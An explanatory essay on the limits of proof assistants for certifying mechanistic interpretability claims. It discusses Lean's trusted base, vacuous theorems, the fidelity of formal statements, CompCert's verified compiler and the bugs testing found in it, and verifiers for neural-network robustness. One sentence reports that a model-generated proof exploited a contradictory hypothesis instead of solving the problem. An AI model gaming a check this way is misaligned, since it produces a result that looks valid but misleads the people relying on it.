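# What proof assistants can and cannot certify about empirical interpretability claims

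## What a proof assistant checks and what an interpretability claim asserts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the numbers and operations inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it arrives at its outputs. Its claims are mostly empirical. A researcher runs a model on some text, records what happens inside, changes something and reports the effect. Formal verification is an older discipline in which people write a claim about a program or a piece of mathematics in an exact language and have a computer check every step of the proof. Researchers have recently begun to combine the two by writing theorems, in programs such as Lean, about the parts of language models and the tools for inspecting them.

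A checked proof establishes that a conclusion follows from stated premises. In interpretability, many of the premises are measurements on one trained model or assumptions about the text it will process, and checking the proof does not test either. Formalising a claim can make it more definite, and can also give people better reason to believe it is true of a real model, but a project can achieve the first without the second.

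### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which a person (or, increasingly, an AI model) writes a theorem in a formal language and a machine checks every step of its proof. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known examples. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem flips (lead drop : ℝ)
    (h1 : lead ≤ 3) (h2 : 3 < drop) :
    lead - drop < 0 := by linarith
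```

In English, it reads: "Let lead and drop be real numbers. Suppose lead is at most 3 and drop is greater than 3. Then lead minus drop is negative. To prove this, run the procedure for linear inequalities." The labels `h1` and `h2` name the hypotheses. The conclusion is between the last standalone colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. Everything before the proof is the formal statement. A larger theorem also depends on definitions. If `flips` mentioned part of a neural network, somebody would have to define that part in Lean, and a mistake in that definition would change the theorem without necessarily making the proof fail.

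`linarith` is a tactic, a program that searches for a proof. Users don't have to trust it, because it produces a full derivation in Lean's minimal core language, and a small program called the kernel checks that derivation against the statement. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say the reference kernel is about 8,000 lines of code. They compare the arrangement to a cryptographic certificate, because the search can be complicated and unreliable as long as the checker is small and sound. A proof written by an unreliable language model can therefore still be valid, and the kernel can check it in the same way.

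Some trust remains, and the name for everything that must be right without the proof checking it is the trusted base. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own kernels, lists the soundness of Lean's logic, the code of the checker, and the hardware and operating system underneath. Running several independently written kernels reduces the risk from a bug in any one of them. (People have found flaws in Lean's tooling, though an interpretability theorem usually has weaker points than that.)

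Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three: that two propositions which imply each other are equal, that related things become equal when grouped into classes, and that an element can be picked from any non-empty collection. Anyone can declare more, but a false axiom can let users prove false statements. The Lean manual's page *Axioms* declares a falsehood as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line.

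`sorry` is a placeholder for a step that the author has not proved. Lean turns it into an axiom that can prove anything, so the author can keep working on the rest of the file. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor's check marks appear beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms flips` lists every axiom that the theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems, including any introduced by `sorry`.

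The list of axioms that Lean reports for a theorem never includes the theorem's hypotheses. In an exchange on the Lean community's chat, Pechersky and Rute (2022) discussed a lemma that derives 3 = 4 from the hypothesis 1 = 2, for which Lean reports no axioms. This is correct behaviour, because the lemma is conditional and its statement includes the condition. So the usual sign of a finished formalisation, "no `sorry`, standard axioms only", gives no information about whether the premises are true.

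### The objects inside the model

Interpretability research mostly studies transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a long list of numbers, and revises those lists through a stack of layers. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sets out most of the vocabulary:

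- *Activations* are the numbers a network computes on a particular input, as opposed to its weights, which training has fixed. The *residual stream* is the running list of activations for each token, from which every component reads and to which it adds its result.
- An *attention head* moves information between token positions. It computes how much weight each position should give to the others and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there.
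- An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately.
- A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that together carry out some behaviour.
- A *feature* is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that corresponds to a concept. Barez and colleagues require it to be both predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it.
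- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. It turns an activation *h* into a mostly zero code *z*, and then computes the reconstruction *b* + *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the feature directions and *b* is a constant.
- A *transcoder* resembles an SAE, but it imitates what a component does: from the input of an MLP, say, it predicts the MLP's output.
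- An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an activation while the model runs. In activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes as the causal tool of most circuit discovery methods, the researcher copies an activation from one run into another and watches the output.

One transformer layer maps the residual stream *h* to *h′* = *h* + Attn(*h*), and then to *h′* + MLP(*h′*). A theorem can start from equations like these, but the interpretability claims people care about are rarely stated in this form.

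### Six parts of one claim

A typical interpretability claim is that a feature detects X and the model uses it to do Y. For example, X could be French text and Y replying in French. A researcher finds an SAE feature that is active on French prompts, deletes it, and sees the model answer in English. The theorem `flips` formalizes the core of this argument. The *lead* is how far the model's score for the French next word exceeds its score for the English one, and the *drop* is how much deleting the feature shrinks that lead. If the drop is larger than the lead, the English word scores higher after the deletion.

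The whole claim has six parts, and different kinds of work settle them.

| Part | The question for the French feature | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical deduction | Do the two inequalities imply that English wins? | The kernel, as it stands |
| Statement fidelity | Is "lead minus drop is negative" what "the model uses it" means? | A human reader, with some help from tests |
| Match with the running code | Does the network in the theorem compute what the real program computes? | A proof about the program, where one exists; otherwise comparison tests |
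| Measured quantities | Are the lead and the drop on the right sides of 3? | The kernel, after someone turns the measurement into an exact computation; otherwise experiment |
| Range of inputs | On which prompts? | The kernel, for an exactly defined set; experiment for French text at large |
| Meaning of the label | Does the feature respond to French, or to accented letters? | Experiment and judgement |

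The deduction in `flips` is trivial, but the deduction in a real paper may run to many pages, and a kernel is good at catching errors in it.

Proof assistants leave people most exposed on statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, makes the optimistic case that although a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is enormous, a human only has to check its short statement. That holds for number theory, but a statement about a transformer depends on many definitions, so there is more to check. For a sense of scale, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) needed around 500 definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematical library for their geometry formalisation in *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56*, and estimated that 40 to 50 of them would take significant work to verify.

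Lean's conventions add further traps, such as defining division by zero as zero. Suppose a theorem assumes that an SAE's relative error, the length of the error divided by the length of the activation, is at most 0.05. At a position where the activation is all zeros, this formal hypothesis holds however bad the reconstruction is. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants for hazards like this one, as well as for false and contradictory statements. Their automatic checkers reported 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong.

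The word "uses" is harder to formalise than any of that. The natural definition, "editing the feature changes the output", can hold even when the model doesn't use the feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recount a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. A toy version has two numbers, *a* and *b*. *a* is 1 on French prompts and 0 on English prompts, and has no effect on the output. The output is 10 times *b*, and *b* is always 0 in ordinary runs. Suppose a researcher picks the direction that points equally along both and copies the French run's component in that direction into an English run. The activation goes from (0, 0) to (½, ½), and the output jumps from 0 to 5. The direction tracks French and editing it changes the output, and one could prove both facts in Lean, yet the model never used *a*. The definition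 can also fail the other way, because deleting a feature that the model does use may change nothing if the model has a backup route.

Software can help check fidelity but does not settle it. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combined AI review with numerical spot checks and a test for empty theorems. On 471 statements about special functions, 4.8% of those this method accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% for a single AI judge. However, it also flagged 45.1% of the correct statements.

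The network in a theorem can also differ from the program that runs on the machine. The equations for a transformer layer given above leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real transformers perform. Barez and colleagues omit it to keep the notation simple, since for a fixed input a simpler operation approximates it well. That is fine in a survey, but a theorem about those equations is about a slightly different network, which computes with exact real numbers where the real one rounds. Software verification has the same problem. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix bugs with checked proofs, lists the step from verified model to executed code among those that are hard to mechanise. Amazon's authorisation language Cedar has a 1,700-line Lean model and 15,700 lines of production code in Rust. According to Freer and Subramanian, the company runs 100 million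 tests a night to check whether the two agree.

Claims about measured quantities need not be empirical. Once the weights, the prompts and the arithmetic are fixed, "the drop exceeds 3 on each of these 500 prompts" is a statement about finitely many numbers, and Lean can in principle compute it, though the computation is large. With activations of 768 numbers and a dictionary of 16,384 features, the SAE's encoder alone takes about 12.6 million multiplications per token. Lean can do this work slowly inside the kernel or hand it to compiled code. Freer and Subramanian say compiled code can be 10,000 times faster, but using it adds the compiler to the trusted base. The easier alternative is to run the model in the usual way and write the result into the theorem as a hypothesis. The result is then a measured premise, meaning a hypothesis supported only by a measurement.

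Some premises cover too many cases to check exhaustively. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study when separate training runs of an SAE must arrive at nearly the same features and codes. The classical condition for unique codes restricts every possible combination of *k* features. With 16,384 features and *k* = 32, there are roughly 10⁹⁹ combinations, so they require the condition only for combinations that arise in the data. Anyone can estimate this weaker condition on a trained SAE, but the conclusion then holds only for data of that kind.

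Exactly what the researcher measured also matters. If the researcher edits the code from *z* to *z′* and puts *b* + *Dz′* back into the model, the model also loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the drop combines the effect of the edit with the effect of that loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using *h* + *D*(*z′* − *z*) instead, which keeps the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. A theorem whose hypothesis refers only to "the drop" is equally valid for either number.

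Mistakes about the range of inputs are harder to notice. The hypotheses of `flips` concern one prompt at a time, whereas experimental papers often report averages. If two prompts each have a lead of 2 and their drops are 7 and 1, the average drop is 4, which is above 3, but the model still answers the second prompt in French. A kernel can check a finite list of prompts one by one. It can also check a claim about infinitely many inputs if someone supplies a sound bound, which is a computed limit guaranteed to hold for every input in a stated set (though it may be loose). "French prompts" is not such a set, because nobody has mathematically defined which strings belong to it.

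The remaining question is whether the label is right. SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how this process fails, notes that the descriptions are prone to be unfaithful. It also describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in arbitrary cases, where another feature activates instead. Testing a label on inputs that might prove it wrong gives better evidence. For the French feature, these would include French without accents, Spanish with them, and English sentences about France. Even a label that passes covers only the "detects" half of the claim. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, reports that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects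 on the output. A proof assistant's kernel cannot settle any of this. One could define "French" as whatever a certain classifier accepts and prove things about that, but whether the classifier is right would still be an empirical question.

### Valid theorems that apply to nothing

Suppose that on some prompt the lead is 2.5 and the drop is 1.2. Hypothesis `h2` is false there, and French is still ahead by 1.3 after the deletion. The theorem `flips` is still valid, but it does not apply to that prompt. Lean cannot detect this because the number 1.2 is not in the file.

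A worse case is a set of hypotheses that no numbers could satisfy. Imagine that the author measures the drop twice, on two different scales, and by mistake enters both results as facts about the same quantity:

```lean
theorem flips_anyway (lead drop : ℝ)
    (h1 : drop < 2) (h2 : 3 < drop) :
    lead - drop < 0 := by linarith
```

No number is both below 2 and above 3, so the hypotheses contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof goes through even though the hypotheses no longer involve the lead. Lean also accepts the theorem if its conclusion is changed to `0 < lead - drop`. Logicians call such a theorem vacuously true because no model, real or imaginary, satisfies its hypotheses.

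A contradiction between two short inequalities is obvious, but even careful people can miss one in a longer statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an olympiad problem about a repeating sequence with a smallest period *N*. The Lean version expressed "smallest" by assuming that no number below *N* is a period. But every sequence trivially repeats after zero steps, so the assumption was contradictory, and a model-generated proof exploited the contradiction instead of solving the problem. Mei and Douglas describe a statement about the zeros of certain functions. An AI judge had approved its translation as faithful, and only a review of the proof showed that two of its hypotheses contradicted each other.

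They responded with a mechanical test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If it still compiles, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. `flips_anyway` fails this test and `flips` passes it. The test catches a contradiction only if the proof uses it, and it cannot detect a hypothesis that is consistent but false of the model in question.

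A more direct safeguard against vacuity is to give an example that satisfies all the hypotheses at once. Daura Serrano and colleagues call vacuity the most important failure that successful compilation cannot rule out, and they acknowledge that their own formalisation contains no such example. It also takes up to 17 published results as hypotheses. An earlier version had 48, and an AI audit found two of them wrong even though the axiom list was clean throughout. One of the two accurately transcribed a published statement that was itself false.

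A lead of 2 and a drop of 4 satisfy the hypotheses of `flips`, which proves that the hypotheses can hold together. Checking whether they hold on a particular French prompt still requires running the model.

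## A verified compiler: CompCert

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions that a processor runs. Compilers have bugs of their own, and the worst silently change what a correct program does. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. Leroy used Rocq both to write the compiler and to prove it correct (*Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, 2009). Engineers now rely on CompCert where a silent error would be dangerous. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear safety platform in which software turns diagrams of control logic into C, and CompCert compiles the C for ARM processors.

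CompCert is a useful yardstick for theorems about interpretability, because its central claim is exact and other researchers have tried hard to break it.

### The semantic preservation theorem

A semantics is an exact account of what the programs in a language do when they run. CompCert's developers wrote one for C and one for the assembly language of each processor the compiler supports (assembly is the human-readable form of processor instructions). The main theorem connects the two. In CompCert's source files it reads:

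```coq
Theorem transf_c_program_preservation:
  forall p tp beh,
  transf_c_program p = OK tp ->
  program_behaves (Asm.semantics tp) beh ->
  exists beh', program_behaves (Csem.semantics p) beh'
            /\ behavior_improves beh' beh.
```

In English, the theorem applies when the compiler accepts a C program p and returns an assembly program tp. For every behaviour beh that tp can have, the rules of C allow p some behaviour beh′, and beh is either the same as beh′ or an improvement on it.

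A behaviour consists of the program's observable inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it stops, runs forever or does something that C leaves undefined. It does not include running time or memory use, so a compiled program can run out of memory on a real machine without contradicting the theorem.

The theorem includes the phrase "some behaviour" because C leaves certain choices to the compiler. In the expression `f() + g()`, C does not specify which function runs first. If `f` prints "a" and `g` prints "b", the source program allows both "ab" and "ba". The compiled program may print "ba" every time, but it must not print "aa".

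"Improvement" covers undefined behaviour, the C term for operations without a defined meaning, such as dividing by zero. Suppose a program prints "start", then divides by zero and never uses the result. The compiled program must still print "start", but it may then crash or skip the division and carry on. Under the theorem, either outcome is an improvement on the undefined operation.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states that if compilation succeeds and the source program runs without undefined behaviour, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. Because of the first condition, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, just as `flips` is valid for prompts where its hypotheses fail. People learn by using CompCert that it accepts the programs they want to compile.

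### How the proof works, pass by pass

CompCert's *Context and motivations*, a page on the project's website, traces the idea back to 1967, when the first proof of a compiler appeared. That compiler translated arithmetic expressions into instructions for a stack machine, which keeps its intermediate results in a pile. For (2 + 3) × 4, the instructions are: push 2, push 3, add, push 4, multiply. The claim to prove is

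run(compile(*e*), *s*) = value(*e*) :: *s*

which means that running the compiled code for *e* on any stack *s* leaves the value of *e* on top of *s*. For a single number this is obvious. For a sum *e*₁ + *e*₂, assume the claim for the two smaller expressions. The code for *e*₁ puts its value *n*₁ on the stack, the code for *e*₂ puts *n*₂ above it, and the add instruction replaces both with *n*₁ + *n*₂. The words "any stack" are essential. If the claim covered only an empty stack, the argument would break down at *e*₂, because by then *n*₁ is already on the stack.

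CompCert's proof has the same structure but is much larger. The 2009 version compiled C to assembly in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages, each with its own formal semantics. One pass chooses processor instructions, another decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, and others remove redundant work. For each pass, the proof defines when a state of the program before the pass matches a state of the program after it. It then shows that whenever the earlier program takes a step, the later one can take some steps with the same inputs and outputs that end in a matching state. Because each pass preserves the program's behaviour, the whole sequence of passes does too.

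Sometimes a compiler pass deletes an instruction, so the later program takes no step where the earlier one takes a step. If that could go on forever, the proof might match an earlier program that loops endlessly with a later program that has stopped. The proof therefore assigns each state a number that must shrink whenever the later program takes no step. Since the number cannot shrink forever, the later program must eventually take a step.

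Matching each source step shows that the compiled program *can* do what the source does, but the theorem covers everything the compiled program *might* do. For most passes, the second follows easily from the first because the program they produce is deterministic and so has only one possible behaviour. CompCert separately handles the choice of evaluation order in C, where the source allows several behaviours.

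Some CompCert passes do not need a proof of their algorithm. For example, an unproved program proposes a register assignment, and a proved checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects it, compilation fails, which the theorem permits. Lean similarly uses its kernel to check the proofs that its tactics produce.

### What the proof takes for granted

CompCert's trusted base is larger than Rocq's kernel. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) borrows a scheme that divides such bases into formal models of parts of the system, parts with no formal model, and the tools that check proofs. CompCert depends on all three. The table draws on Monniaux and Boulmé's analysis and on the list in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), which adds two optimisations to CompCert.

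| What must be right | How an error could get in | How people can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal semantics of C | It gives an operation the wrong meaning | Execute the semantics on sample programs and compare the results with other compilers |
| Formal semantics of assembly | It omits a limit of the real instructions | Run the instructions on a chip |
| Front end, which turns ordinary C into the form the proof covers | It misreads the program before the proved part starts | Compile many programs and run them |
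| Final expansion into real instructions; assembler and linker | They produce different instructions from the ones in the proof | Inspect the finished file |
| Conventions for calling other compilers' code | Two pieces of code disagree about where to find an argument | Link mixed code and run it |
| Rocq's logic and kernel | The kernel accepts a false proof | Check the proof with another kernel |
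| Translation of CompCert from Rocq to OCaml, and the OCaml compiler | The compiler that runs differs from the one in the proof | Test the finished compiler |

As the last row shows, CompCert's developers produce a runnable program by translating their Rocq code into the language OCaml and compiling it with an ordinary compiler that has not been proved correct.

Monniaux and Boulmé also examine how CompCert calls outside algorithms, such as the one that proposes register assignments. Rocq treats an outside algorithm as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input, but an OCaml program can keep hidden state and return a different output the second time. If that happens, a proof that relies on the two outputs being equal doesn't hold for the OCaml program, even though it is valid for a mathematical function.

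### Where testers found the bugs

The best evidence on whether verification made CompCert more reliable comes from testing that did not rely on the proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool the researchers built to generate random C programs. Each program avoids undefined behaviour, so it has only one correct result, and it ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and settings and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong, and nobody had to work out the right answer by hand.

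Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert compiled the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` incorrectly. In C, the right-hand side is a signed integer, either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true. CompCert treated that side as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295 and makes the comparison false. Yang and colleagues traced this bug and five similar ones to the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time.

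Two more bugs came from the formal semantics of the PowerPC processor. CompCert had generated an instruction with the offset −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset field cannot hold anything below −32,768. The semantics omitted this limit, so the proof was correct about a processor that accepts a wider range of offsets than the real one. The assembler caught the error.

After the front-end reports, Leroy extended the proved part to cover C's rules for converting between number types. Yang and colleagues then spent about six CPU-years testing the development version and found no case where it generated wrong code, though they found such cases in every other compiler they tested.

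The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC, and a simpler compiler would have fewer bugs even without a proof. The location of the bugs is stronger evidence that the proof helped. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs were in the middle of the compiler, where most optimisations take place. Csmith found none in the middle of CompCert, which is the part the proof covered.

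Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found the same pattern in distributed systems. They reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the shim layer, the hand-written code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching.

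In a shim bug, for example, a proof might assume that each network message arrives whole, while the real network sometimes delivers one in two pieces. The server then fails even though the protocol is correct under the proof's assumption.

In both studies, the proofs appear to have removed nearly all the bugs from the parts they covered, and the remaining bugs were in the premises and the connecting code. A theorem about a language model also relies on code outside the proof to extract activations, choose prompts and copy measurements into hypotheses.

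### What a proof costs now

For a long time the main argument against verification was the amount of work it required. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post on the website of Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, reports that CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

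AI models have since reduced the work that verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed random data to a library and check for crashes. They turned each test into a theorem stating that the program exits normally on every input below a set size. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the size limit was 64 MB, the proofs covered 239 such tests, and the work took a few weeks.

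The proofs total about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

The theorems are about compiled code, so they require trusting a model of the RISC-V processor and of Linux, but not a C compiler. They cover only single-threaded programs and establish only the outcomes that the fuzz tests checked for. Claude also found bugs and patched some of them before finishing a proof. In those cases the theorem applies to the patched library and guarantees nothing about the old version.

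Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) aimed at a richer specification in *AlphaProof Code*. Their system at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal, including that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which the kernel can check. The result also depends on about 26,000 trusted lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. These lines specify the security properties and describe how ARM processors behave.

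People are still partly responsible for writing the trusted lines. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify parts of a data compression library. The agents worked through 1,595 sessions on one function, while humans kept the final say over models and specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude more generally that as proofs take less effort, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this expertise, but the projects above support their conclusion.

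Another part of Anthropic's project shows how people can test a specification. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that the interpreter follows a formal semantics of Python. The proof could not establish that this semantics matches the Python people use, so the team also ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The disagreements, about 850 programs, were known edge cases.

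### Fetzer's objection

All of these proofs are about models of machines. In *Program Verification* (1988, reprinted in 2001), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that this undermines the whole project of verifying programs. He thought verification researchers used "program" in two senses: an abstract object with exact rules, which people can prove theorems about, and something that makes a physical machine act. No proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Even if a proof establishes that a program outputs 4, whether a particular computer displays 4 depends on its circuits, and evidence about circuits comes from observation.

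Fetzer's article caused an uproar. In *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), a letter to the journal that had published the article, ten computer scientists replied that Fetzer had mistaken the goal of verification. They said it does not aim at an absolute guarantee of correctness.

In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) answers the stronger claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is true of everything, the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim of impossibility, but such a proof gives no information about the program, so it leaves Fetzer's worry about physical machines unanswered.

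Fetzer's position was milder than his critics took it to be. In a later online exchange, he insisted that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. On that view, a proof about software resembles an engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold. The calculation is valid, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the figures for the strength of the steel.

Fetzer was right that no proof excludes a faulty chip, and Anthropic's theorems leave out faulty hardware too. How much this matters depends on the evidence that the machine matches its formal model. For CompCert that evidence is good, because Csmith's programs ran on real computers, so those six CPU-years tested the proved code, the unproved code and the hardware together. Many projects also share this premise. A mistake in a formal model of ARM could affect every proof that uses the model, so many people have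 a reason to look for it.

The same gap exists for neural networks, where a program built to verify them can give wrong results if it ignores rounding errors.

### What a theorem about an explanation would need

*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) describes compilers as "complicated programs with a simple specification". The specification is simple because the hard part is in the semantics of the source and target languages. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told ETAPS, a European association for software research, that defining a realistic semantics for C was one of the project's first challenges. But C already had a written standard and several compilers to compare against, so people could settle disagreements about whether the formal version was right.

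The weights and the rules of arithmetic fix what a trained network computes, much as the assembly semantics fixes what compiled code does. But nobody wrote a source program that training then translated into weights. To prove a theorem like CompCert's, a researcher has to use the explanation of the network as the source program.

Take the claim that a model uses a certain feature to reply in French. A first attempt at a source program might be "If the feature is active, choose the French word; otherwise choose the English one." This is precise enough to compare with the model, but it predicts only which of two words the model will choose, without giving probabilities or covering the rest of the vocabulary. CompCert's theorem would be false if the compiler mistranslated a single valid program. If this explanation agrees with the model on 97% of prompts, however, someone has to decide whether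 that is enough, and on which prompts, and no standard document contains the answer.

If CompCert's output disagrees with the C program, the compiler is wrong, because the program defines what the output should do. An interpretability explanation is supposed to describe the network, so when the two disagree, the explanation is wrong, and a researcher can add exceptions to it until it matches. With enough exceptions, the explanation becomes a copy of the network, which matches perfectly but doesn't explain anything. A useful specification would therefore have to limit an explanation's size as well as its error, and researchers have not agreed on how to set either limit.

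Interpretability premises are also harder to reuse than premises about hardware. A formal model of an ARM chip can be reused for every program that runs on the chip. If someone measures that deleting a feature shrinks the French word's lead by 4, the result holds for one language model and one set of prompts, and they have to measure it again after further training.

These difficulties shrink when the claim is only about a network's inputs and outputs. "Changing any pixel of this image by at most 1% does not change the predicted label" is an exact statement about a given network that a person can write down without explaining how the network works.

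## Robustness certificates for neural networks

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove an exact claim about a network's inputs and outputs. The user supplies a trained network *N*, a set *X* of inputs and a forbidden set *F* of outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that

*N*(*x*) ∉ *F* for every *x* in *X*.

For the claim about changing an image's pixels by at most 1%, *X* contains every image within 1% of the original at each pixel, and *F* contains every output in which another label scores at least as high as the original one. Researchers call this property local robustness, and a proof of it is a robustness certificate. They care about it because networks give different labels to many pairs of images that look identical to a human.

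Testing cannot settle the claim because there are too many images to check. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, *X* already contains more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images.

### Bounding a two-neuron network

Most of the networks that people verify use the function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

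*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

Let *X* be the interval from −1 to 1, and let the forbidden outputs be those with *y* ≥ 1.5.

Interval arithmetic runs the network on ranges instead of single numbers. Since *x* and −*x* both lie in [−1, 1], *h*₁ and *h*₂ both lie in [0, 1], and their sum *y* lies in [0, 2]. This bound is sound because each step keeps every value that could occur, and it would be enough to prove that *y* never reaches 2.5. But it is loose, because the network computes the absolute value of *x*, which never exceeds 1. An output of 2 would require *x* to be 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, and interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons reading the same input.

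One remedy, called branch and bound, is to split the input range. On [−1, 0], *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ lies in [0, 1], so *y* is at most 1. On [0, 1], *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ lies in [0, 1], so *y* is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove a bound of 1 on the whole range, which a single pass could not.

Another remedy, linear bound propagation, is to carry formulas in *x* through the network instead of plain numbers. On [−1, 1], ReLU(*x*) is never above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is never above (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these lines, *x* cancels and the result is *y* ≤ 1, without any splitting. This bound happens to be exact, but in a deep network the lines are loose too, and the slack accumulates from layer to layer.

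### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A sound verifier never certifies a false claim. If it is also complete, then given enough time it either proves the claim or produces a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output is forbidden. Interval arithmetic alone is incomplete, since for *y* ≥ 1.5 it can only return "unknown".

Splitting into cases by whether each neuron's input is positive or negative can make a ReLU verifier complete. Once every sign is fixed, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to bound exactly. But *n* neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, too many to check one by one even in a network with 300 neurons, so good verifiers rule out most of them in bulk.

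Guy Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-complete, even for simple ReLU networks. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Verification can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then *s* = *a* + *b* + (1 − *c*) counts the true parts of the clause, and ReLU(1 − *s*) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Let the network's first output be 1 minus the sum of these terms over all the clauses, so that it equals 1 only when every clause holds. A second output can detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, so that only genuine solutions produce forbidden outputs.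 A counterexample then solves the puzzle, and a certificate proves that the puzzle has no solution. If a verifier were fast on every network, it would be fast on every such puzzle.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built this way from 50 puzzles with solutions and 50 without. It is meant to catch faulty verifiers, since the organisers know the right answer to each instance in advance.

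### What verifiers can do now

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances, each with a network, a claim and a time limit.

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, by proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

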